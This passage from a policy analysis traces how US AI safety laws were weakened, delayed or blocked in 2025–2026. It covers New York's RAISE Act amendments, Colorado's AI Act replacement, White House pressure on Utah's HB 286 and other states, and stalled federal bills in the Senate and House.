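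Legislators had already made some cuts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier drafts contained a third-party audit and whistleblower protections, but Phillips-Robins and Singer found neither in the text that passed in June. That text would have required developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training to publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would have barred them from releasing a model in New York if this created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

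A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can do more than sign or veto it. She can agree to sign on condition that the legislature later changes the law, and New Yorkers call these changes chapter amendments. The procedure usually works as follows:

1. The legislature passes a bill, often in June, and the governor has until the end of the year to act on it.
2. The governor's staff and the sponsors negotiate changes.
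3. The governor signs the original bill, unchanged.
4. Legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes, usually in January, and the legislature passes it.

Until the fourth step is complete, the original text is the law. The deal is political, so no court would enforce it, but if legislators broke it, the governor could veto their next bills. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), Hochul actively uses this process instead of vetoing bills.

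Chapter amendments give a governor more influence than a veto alone. In the earlier example based on Tsebelis's theory, the governor's ideal point was 1.2, so she would sign either a bill requiring developers to publish frameworks (1) or one requiring them to publish test results (2). If she can only sign or veto, the sponsors can send her the test-results bill, which they prefer. If she can make a counteroffer, she can demand the framework bill, which is closer to her ideal, and both chambers will accept because they prefer it to no law.

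Hochul's opening counteroffer replaced the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, according to MultiState. At first she treated the proposal as her best offer, and the talks stalled.

The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, then won back several points. Developers must still report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty applies if they reasonably believe that one has occurred. The June text also covered threats that a developer believed to be imminent. Safety plans must describe in detail how a developer handles its risks, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the state's financial regulator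 will oversee the law and will have broader authority than California's agencies do.

New York's AI safety and transparency bill lost its ban on risky releases, and a developer now only has to include a warning in its safety plan. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that developers no longer have to publish the safety plan before releasing a model.

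The amended law also uses revenue instead of spending on computing power to decide which companies it covers. City & State New York points out that many AI developers raise and spend enormous sums while earning little, and that the June version would also have covered Chinese companies with lower revenue. The change weakens the law because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model without taking on the full set of duties, although its model could be as dangerous as any other.

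Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier. The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, postponed enforcement to January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, like the bills in Virginia and Connecticut, covered high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. It shows that opponents can keep fighting a law after the governor signs it.

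Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 "with reservations". He asked legislators to revise it before its effective date of February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act would have required developers to document the risk that their systems discriminated, and to tell the attorney general about any major risk. Companies using the systems would have had to run risk-management programs, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision about them, and offer an appeal.

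Polis set up a task force of businesses, consumer groups and labor advocates to improve the law. After months of talks, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's author, introduced a rewrite, SB 318, on April 28, 2025. It exempted more small businesses, narrowed the right to appeal and removed the duty to report risks proactively. TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports TechNet's complaints that the bill still did not make clear when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision and gave companies only seven days to correct a violation. A lobbyist for the state's AFL-CIO, a labor federation, said her side had already given business 90% of what it wanted. Rodriguez concluded that there was no consensus, and the committee killed the bill at his request.

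SB 318 failed partly because the stricter 2024 law would remain if it did. Labor and consumer groups therefore had little reason to give up more, and business groups could hope for a better offer before the law took effect. At the same hearing, Republican senator Mark Baisley proposed delaying the law until January 1, 2027, but Democrats voted this down along party lines. In a special session later that year, legislators could agree only on moving the start date to June 30, 2026.

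By the next spring, supporters of the 2024 law were in a weaker position. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act. A company blog by Enterprise DNA reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the Colorado law in court, that the US Justice Department joined the case, and that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27, 2026. If so, rejecting a compromise no longer guaranteed that the stricter law would take effect. The suspension cannot fully explain the rewrite, because Polis had asked for one two years earlier.

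A working group that included legislators and staff from the governor's and attorney general's offices broke the deadlock. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and Rodriguez was again a sponsor. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law has no duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

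ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists transparency, disclosure and record-keeping as duties that survived, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The 2024 act never took effect, and its replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date that Democrats had rejected in 2025.

### Duties before and after

For SB 53, the "before" column shows the July 2025 version, with the committee's additions and the $10 million fine that legislators later cut. For the other two laws, it shows the text the legislature first passed.

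| Law | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| SB 53 | Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| SB 53 | Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| SB 53 | Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Release with unreasonable risk | Banned | Warning in the safety plan |
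| RAISE Act | Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act | Test for coverage | Spending on training | Revenue |
| RAISE Act | Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Colorado | Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Impact assessments | Yearly | None |
| Colorado | Notice to people affected | Yes | Yes |

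In both frontier laws, legislators kept the duties to publish and report but cut the provisions that would have let someone else check a developer's work or challenge its decision to release a model.

### Empty laws or a first step

One reading is that these cuts left little of value. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. In July, the Assembly committee had made the best case for the audit when it compared developers without outside oversight to students who grade their own exams. Under the signed law, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds, tests its own models and summarizes the results. It may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

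The penalties are low, too. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since only companies with more than $500 million count as large. If the attorney general had a one-in-five chance of detecting a violation, the expected fine would be at most $200,000. A developer rushing to release a model might well accept that risk, although bad publicity could cost it more than the fine.

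Even in its weakened form, California's law created new legal duties. Before 2026, a developer in the state could abandon its published safety framework without breaking any law on frontier models. Now it must publish a framework, explain any important change and follow what it has written. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation. These duties are useful even if most leading developers already did much of this voluntarily, because a developer can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient.

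The other reading is that the cuts were needed to pass any law at all, and that later legislators can add to it. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bores likewise said that New York had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". The best evidence for this view is that in July 2026 Illinois's governor signed a law requiring a third-party audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three states' laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which each state adds something new.

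This defense has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the concessions were necessary. SB 53 probably did need to be milder than SB 1047 for Newsom to sign it, but it is not known whether he would have vetoed it over an audit that started in 2030. The committee that added the audit approved the bill with no votes against, so legislators were not the obstacle. In New York, sponsors held out against Hochul's supposed best offer and got a better law.

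Second, legislators can weaken an already weak law. Colorado's legislators reopened theirs before anyone had to comply with it, and the replacement requires less. The same could happen to the frontier laws, although companies that already do most of what a law requires have less reason to seek its repeal.

Evidence on compliance would help decide between these readings, but little was public by late 2026. Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force that year. California's first public summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027, when the New York and Colorado laws take effect. The summaries will be anonymous and combine reports from all developers, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will therefore be unable to tell which company had an incident, though they can compare the frameworks and model reports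 that developers publish. A low total will also be hard to interpret, because SB 53 leaves out most incidents in which nobody was hurt.

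## White House pressure on Republican state legislatures

In early 2026, Republican legislators in several states introduced AI safety bills, and the Trump administration pressed some of them to weaken or drop the bills. The White House has no formal part in making state law, but the administration can sue a state, withhold federal money and appeal to party loyalty. The best-documented case is Utah's HB 286, which follows the California and New York model.

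### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed his order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Congress had already refused to override those laws, most clearly in a 99–1 Senate vote that July. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so it relies mainly on lawsuits and money.

The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It can argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.

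The secretary of commerce had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. They would lose whatever remained after they had paid for their networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports one analyst's estimate that this leftover money is more than $22 billion of the program's $42.45 billion. Other federal agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants. A state could meet those conditions by agreeing not to enforce its law.

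Trump's advisers also had to draft a federal law to override conflicting state laws, but the draft could not propose overriding state laws on child safety. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* pointed out that this exception applies only to the draft, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House on January 20, 2026. The amended text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Most duties applied only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million:

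- Safety plans. A developer would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. If it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use, it would also have needed a child-protection plan.
- Test results. Before releasing a new frontier model, it would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators had taken part.
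- Incident reports. It would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI policy office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk.
- Whistleblower protection. Employees could have reported dangers anonymously within the company. Anyone punished for reporting could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

The maximum fines were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. The bill did not require independent audits or ban risky releases. It was stricter than California's law in one respect, because developers would have had to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt.

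A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record support from several parents' and child-safety groups. TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, spoke against the bill. In a January poll, more than 90% of Utah voters surveyed supported each part of the bill, but two advocacy groups commissioned the poll, and one of them, the Secure AI Project, helped Fiefia present the bill.

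Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, a leading voice on AI in the legislature, already had doubts about HB 286. He had said in December that Trump's order would not stop Utah from governing how AI interacts with consumers, according to *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025). But he worried that HB 286 might influence how companies built their models. He told Deseret News (2026) in January that the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order" and needed work. Fiefia answered such criticism in committee by saying the bill would not affect development. It did not tell developers how to build a model, but one purpose of requiring them to publish test results is to influence what they release.

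### The memo of February 12

On February 5, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means putting it on hold without a vote. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no legal argument and proposed no amendments.

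In its story on the memo, Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. According to a source, one official said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

Utah legislators suggested a reason that the memo did not give. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state telling the federal government "what to do on national security". The bill's text gives these concerns little support, because it excluded lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk and let developers leave information out of their published documents to protect national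 security.

Schultz said the House would keep studying the bill, but the House never took a final vote on it. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and formally killed it on March 6, when the session ended, according to the timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

### How far the memo ended the bill

Supporters blamed the White House. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* that the memo had caused enough confusion and disagreement "to doom it".

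The order of events makes this less certain. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but PRIA's timeline places it a week after. KUER reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February. The memo therefore cannot explain why the House put the bill on hold. Private pressure might, since the White House's conversations with Fiefia may have begun before February 5, but Snider's reasons are unclear.

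A circled bill can still pass. On March 4 the Utah Senate circled another of Fiefia's AI bills, HB 438, and took it up again the next day. The House had four weeks to take up HB 286 again but did not. The memo is a good explanation, because Schultz cited the administration's concerns when he said legislators would study the bill further.

The defeat of HB 438 also suggests that HB 286 might have failed even without the memo. HB 438 would have regulated companion chatbots, which simulate relationships with their users. Cullimore favored this kind of consumer protection and cosponsored the bill. The House passed it 68–1, but the Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). HB 286 would probably have had a harder time in the Senate, since Cullimore already had doubts about it.

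The memo most likely ended the bill's remaining chance in the House, but the bill may well have failed anyway. The administration's influence also went beyond the memo, since Cullimore had cited the executive order in arguing against the bill three weeks earlier.

### The child-safety exception

A February 2026 opinion piece in Deseret News accused the White House of breaking its word. It said that the order's language and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had both made clear that the new powers would not be used against child-safety rules. The piece called this assurance "misleading" because the administration's first major target was a Republican bill in Utah that included child-protection plans.

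This is a fair complaint about the political promise, but not about the order's text. The exception limited only what Trump's advisers could put in a draft federal law. HB 286 also went well beyond child safety, as Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator who was glad the bill died, pointed out in AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). He cited the bill's whistleblower protections and public disclosure of risks.

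The critics argued more convincingly that the bill was not "unfixable". If the White House objected only to the rules on catastrophic risk, it could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the child-protection plans. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that the responsible answer to a flawed bill was to suggest changes. The White House proposed fixes in Tennessee two months later.

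### The case for one national rule

The administration argues that 50 different sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow the United States in its competition with China. In March 2026 it published a framework for a federal law that would override state laws it considered too burdensome but allow some child protections. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, used the framework to oppose Tennessee's bill. Bos (2026) argued that requiring safety plans, risk disclosures and quarterly reports amounts to regulating AI development, which the framework would bar states from doing. She also cited the framework's principle that states should not punish developers when other people use their models to break the law.

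The case for a national rule is strongest when a state tries to control how companies build a model. Customers across the country use the same model, so one state's rules could determine what people in other states get.

The argument is weaker against HB 286's requirements. The $500 million revenue threshold spared start-ups from nearly all of the duties. The bill fined companies for breaking its own rules, such as failing to publish a plan or report an incident, not for crimes that customers committed with a model. The state could also have accepted compliance with federal reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules were at least as strict. Differences between states would still have caused some extra work, since Utah's bill allowed 15 days for most incident reports and New York allows 72 hours, but this would probably have been a small burden for a few very large companies.

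Congress was still stalled on federal AI regulation six months after the order, Fortune (2026) reported in June, so there was no national rule to replace state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, accepted the administration's argument against a patchwork of laws but wanted states to keep their powers until Congress acted. "When you have no regulation, what you have is the wild west," she said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

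### Pressure on other Republican-led states

Axios reported that White House officials asked for changes to bills in Tennessee and Nebraska that had originally resembled the California and New York laws. Some people familiar with the talks described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. The White House said it was eager to work with partners on a national framework.

Tennessee Senator Ken Yager told a committee on April 7 that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said the bill would no longer regulate companies just for developing frontier models and would cover "only chatbots". MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* noted that Yager had promoted the bill with its frontier model rules two weeks earlier.

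Despite the concession, the Senate sent the bill back to committee on April 15. The House passed its own amended version 94–0 the next day, but LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) lists no Senate vote on it.

Senator Tanya Storer's bill in Nebraska had cleared its committee 7–0, and nobody had testified against it, according to the Nebraska Legislature. Legislators narrowed it to chatbots too, but it still failed. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records that the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17.

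Florida's bill mainly aimed to protect children and prevent the misuse of people's likenesses. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, supported it, and the state Senate passed it. But House Speaker Daniel Perez said in March that he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

Legislators in Louisiana and Missouri worried about losing federal broadband money. Louisiana representative Vincent Cox said that the governor's office had asked him to shelve two AI bills. He said in Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) that he liked his legislation but would not risk the funds because "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money". Other Louisiana legislators withdrew bills after hearing that federal officials had threatened the funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump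 White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

Missouri's bill dealt with liability rather than testing, covering harm caused by AI. Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reported that it stalled in the state Senate because lawmakers feared losing nearly $900 million. The bill's sponsor objected that Texas had passed AI laws without losing any money, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

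The funding threat worked before the administration had defined which laws were "onerous". The definition was due in March but had not appeared by April 8, Broadband Breakfast reported. The delay may have made the threat more effective, since legislators could not be sure that any version of a bill would avoid that label. A state considering a frontier testing law also has a particular reason to give in, because it alone would lose the money, while people in every state can already read the safety plans that California's law makes developers publish.

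### Republican resistance

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, publicly disagreed with the White House. At a governors' summit in Washington in February, he said that AI "regulation should be left to the states". But he distinguished between building a model to compete with China and selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and promised to intervene in the second case. His remarks therefore supported HB 286's child-protection rules more clearly than its rules on catastrophic risk.

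Fifty-one Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on March 3, asking him to stop trying to block state AI laws, including those from Republican legislatures. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they praised his AI policy but argued that states should be free to test policies that might later inform national ones. They offered to work with the administration on consistent rules.

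The letter shows that discontent was widespread, but not how much power the discontented lawmakers had. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026). Thirteen signers came from Ohio and only two from Utah, including Paul Cutler, who had chaired the committee hearing on HB 286. Fiefia and McKell did not sign, nor did any legislator from Florida, Louisiana, Missouri or Nebraska.

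Fiefia ran for the state Senate that spring against McCay, the incumbent who had welcomed the bill's failure. He made AI regulation central to his campaign and won the Republican primary in June, with 69% of about 7,300 votes in an early count by the Daily Herald. Opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning the nomination, though other issues may have mattered more to voters. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate.

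## Bills that never reach a vote in Congress and Massachusetts

Most AI bills in Congress end without a final vote, as HB 286 did in Utah's House. Members of Congress proposed several kinds of federal testing duties in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluations in July, but five months later six negotiators had still not agreed on the larger bill that contains it.

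### Who controls the timetable

A bill in Congress usually starts in a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If House leaders then keep the bill off the floor, members can force a vote with a discharge petition, but the petition needs 218 signatures, so some members of the majority party have to defy their leaders.

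By custom, the Senate majority leader decides which bills to bring up. A contested bill can take days of floor time before the vote to end debate. That vote requires 60 senators, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats in 2026, so an AI bill also needed Democratic votes.

A senator can ask the chamber to pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, and it passes without a recorded vote unless another senator objects. If even one does, the bill can still pass later, but its sponsor again needs the majority leader's help and, usually, 60 votes.

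The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent because it saves time. When a bill is contested, any senator can block the request by objecting. If each of the 99 senators other than the one making the request independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the request would still fail about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^99 ≈ 0.63).

### The Senate talks of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to the danger. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick way to pass a law.

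Senators already had a bill in progress. Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Thune and Klobuchar had moved a similar bill out of committee in the previous Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report of September 11, the new draft combined three elements:

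- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, and would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The draft went beyond a modest testing requirement because it included the power to block releases. It was surprising that Republican leaders were discussing such a power, though the senators had published no text and were still debating how much power the government should have.

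They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks but wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell had posted her concerns on social media, and that the draft was still the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year.

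Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said his committee was working hard on another markup, but that holding it depended on agreement between the parties.

Republican leaders outside the talks had little enthusiasm for a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on AI companies: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Johnson feared that the United States would lose its lead over China if AI development halted. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson's argument about China applies to a moratorium, which the Senate draft did not propose, and is weaker against a testing requirement.

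Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He planned to seek unanimous consent for it on September 16. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the lame-duck session afterwards.

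The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that day in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Both senators said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

The negotiators never produced a text that both parties accepted. The short session made agreement harder, and Trump's opposition gave Republicans a reason not to offer more. Public alarm made senators talk about AI more urgently, but it did not settle who should test models or what should happen to state laws. Control of the floor does not explain this failure well. Thune controlled the Senate's timetable, but he was writing the bill himself and had no need to avoid a vote on it.

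### Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Board bill

On the same day, September 29, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models before their release. Cruz objected, and the request failed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

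Warner tried the shortcut because he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections, which left the Senate no time for committee work and days of debate. The main argument for pre-release access is that someone other than the developer can find a danger before the public gets the model. Klobuchar wanted something similar from the talks.

Cruz was open to some legislation on the subject, and had written that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. He may have objected to Warner's bill because passing it would have given Democrats an important part of what they wanted from those talks, leaving Republicans with less to offer in exchange for overriding state laws. This is an inference from his position in the talks.

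There was also a practical reason not to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which would have created a new federal body without a floor debate. A 45-day wait before each release could be costly for developers whose competitors release models every few months. Senators could have examined that cost in a markup and perhaps shortened the wait for minor updates.

A day later, Cruz alone blocked another AI bill, which would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, is also a Republican, so party alone does not explain his objections.

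A single objection is weak evidence about what the whole Senate thinks. Nobody had to vote on Warner's bill, so it might have had 60 supporters or only 40. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill, but it can't advance unless the objector changes his mind or the majority leader schedules a vote.

### Audits in the House bills

House members drafted more detailed duties. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, joined by two more members of each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covers large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

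These developers would have to publish safety frameworks that explain how they judge catastrophic risk, protect model weights, respond to safety incidents and manage risks from models they use internally. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as California does. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation.

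The draft would also require audits twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. In exchange, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, taking its frontier-model rules from the larger draft. The bill would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would also require risk-management frameworks and incident reports, and its requirements would vary by developer size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill,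 CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Other House bills would require less of developers, or something different. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), authorize funding for it. A bill introduced on June 25 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a kill switch and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns, which goes well beyond testing.

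House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) singles out one measure that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. That description fits the FRONTIER Act, though the act may not have been one of the 11.

The main proposals differed in who would check a developer's work:

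| Proposal | Who would test or check | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | In dispute | No published text; talks stalled by September 29 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No Senate floor vote by mid-September |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Federal board with pre-release access | Cruz objected on September 29 |
| Great American AI Act | Outside auditors, twice a year | Discussion draft |
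| FRONTIER Act | Outside auditors | Introduced July 23 |

A wait of a few months after committee approval does not prove that House leaders were deliberately delaying the bills, since many bills wait longer and an election was close. But leaders did find time for a bill on data centers' electricity costs, which the House passed on September 16, according to Broadband Breakfast. That bill would make state regulators consider whether data centers should pay the full cost of the new power they need. Johnson also preferred self-regulation, so he had little reason to schedule a bill with mandatory audits.

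### Testing duties in exchange for state powers

Both the Senate draft and the Great American AI Act offer supporters of regulation federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for the preemption that opponents of state regulation want. Each party needs the other's votes in the Senate, but this trade keeps failing because many people on each side would rather have no deal than accept the other side's terms.

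If Congress reaches no deal, Democrats and safety groups still have the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and states can add duties that Congress will not pass. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, complained that the House draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and he called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

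Trahan's office replied that the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. This is a good answer on testing duties alone, because the draft's audits would be more frequent than the yearly ones in Illinois, and California and New York require no audits. But the bill would bar states from adding stricter duties on development for three years, a long time for this technology, and Congress could extend the ban before it expired.

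The draft's boundary between development and use is also unclear. Trahan's office said states would keep their powers over how people use and deploy AI. But if a state orders chatbots to refuse certain requests from children, a company may have to retrain its model to comply, even though the rule is about use. A court would have to decide whether such a law "specifically" regulates development. Trahan's office also listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override, so the exchange covered more than frontier safety.

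Many Republicans can also accept having no deal. Without a deal, developers have no general federal duty to test, and the administration can still use lawsuits and broadband funding against state laws. Trump also ordered voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models in June, and a voluntary accord followed in September. A Republican who wants to preempt state laws therefore has to decide whether preemption is worth accepting audits or government testing. The Senate rejected preemption without such duties 99–1 in 2025.

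Changing the strength of the duties may not help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Democrats lose 7 points and Republicans gain 4 if states lose their powers. Stronger federal duties benefit Democrats more but also hurt Republicans more.

| Federal duty | Democrats' net result | Republicans' net result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety frameworks | 2 − 7 = −5 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Outside audits | 5 − 7 = −2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
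| Government tests and power to block releases | 9 − 7 = +2 | 4 − 9 = −5 |

Each side gets zero if there is no deal, so neither will accept a bill that leaves it worse off. A light bill benefits only the Republicans, a strict one benefits only the Democrats, and the compromise with audits benefits neither. Limiting preemption to three years may not solve the problem. If the limit cut the Democrats' loss from preemption to 4 and the Republicans' gain to 2, Democrats would accept the compromise with audits (5 − 4 = +1), but Republicans would still refuse it (2 − 5 = −3).

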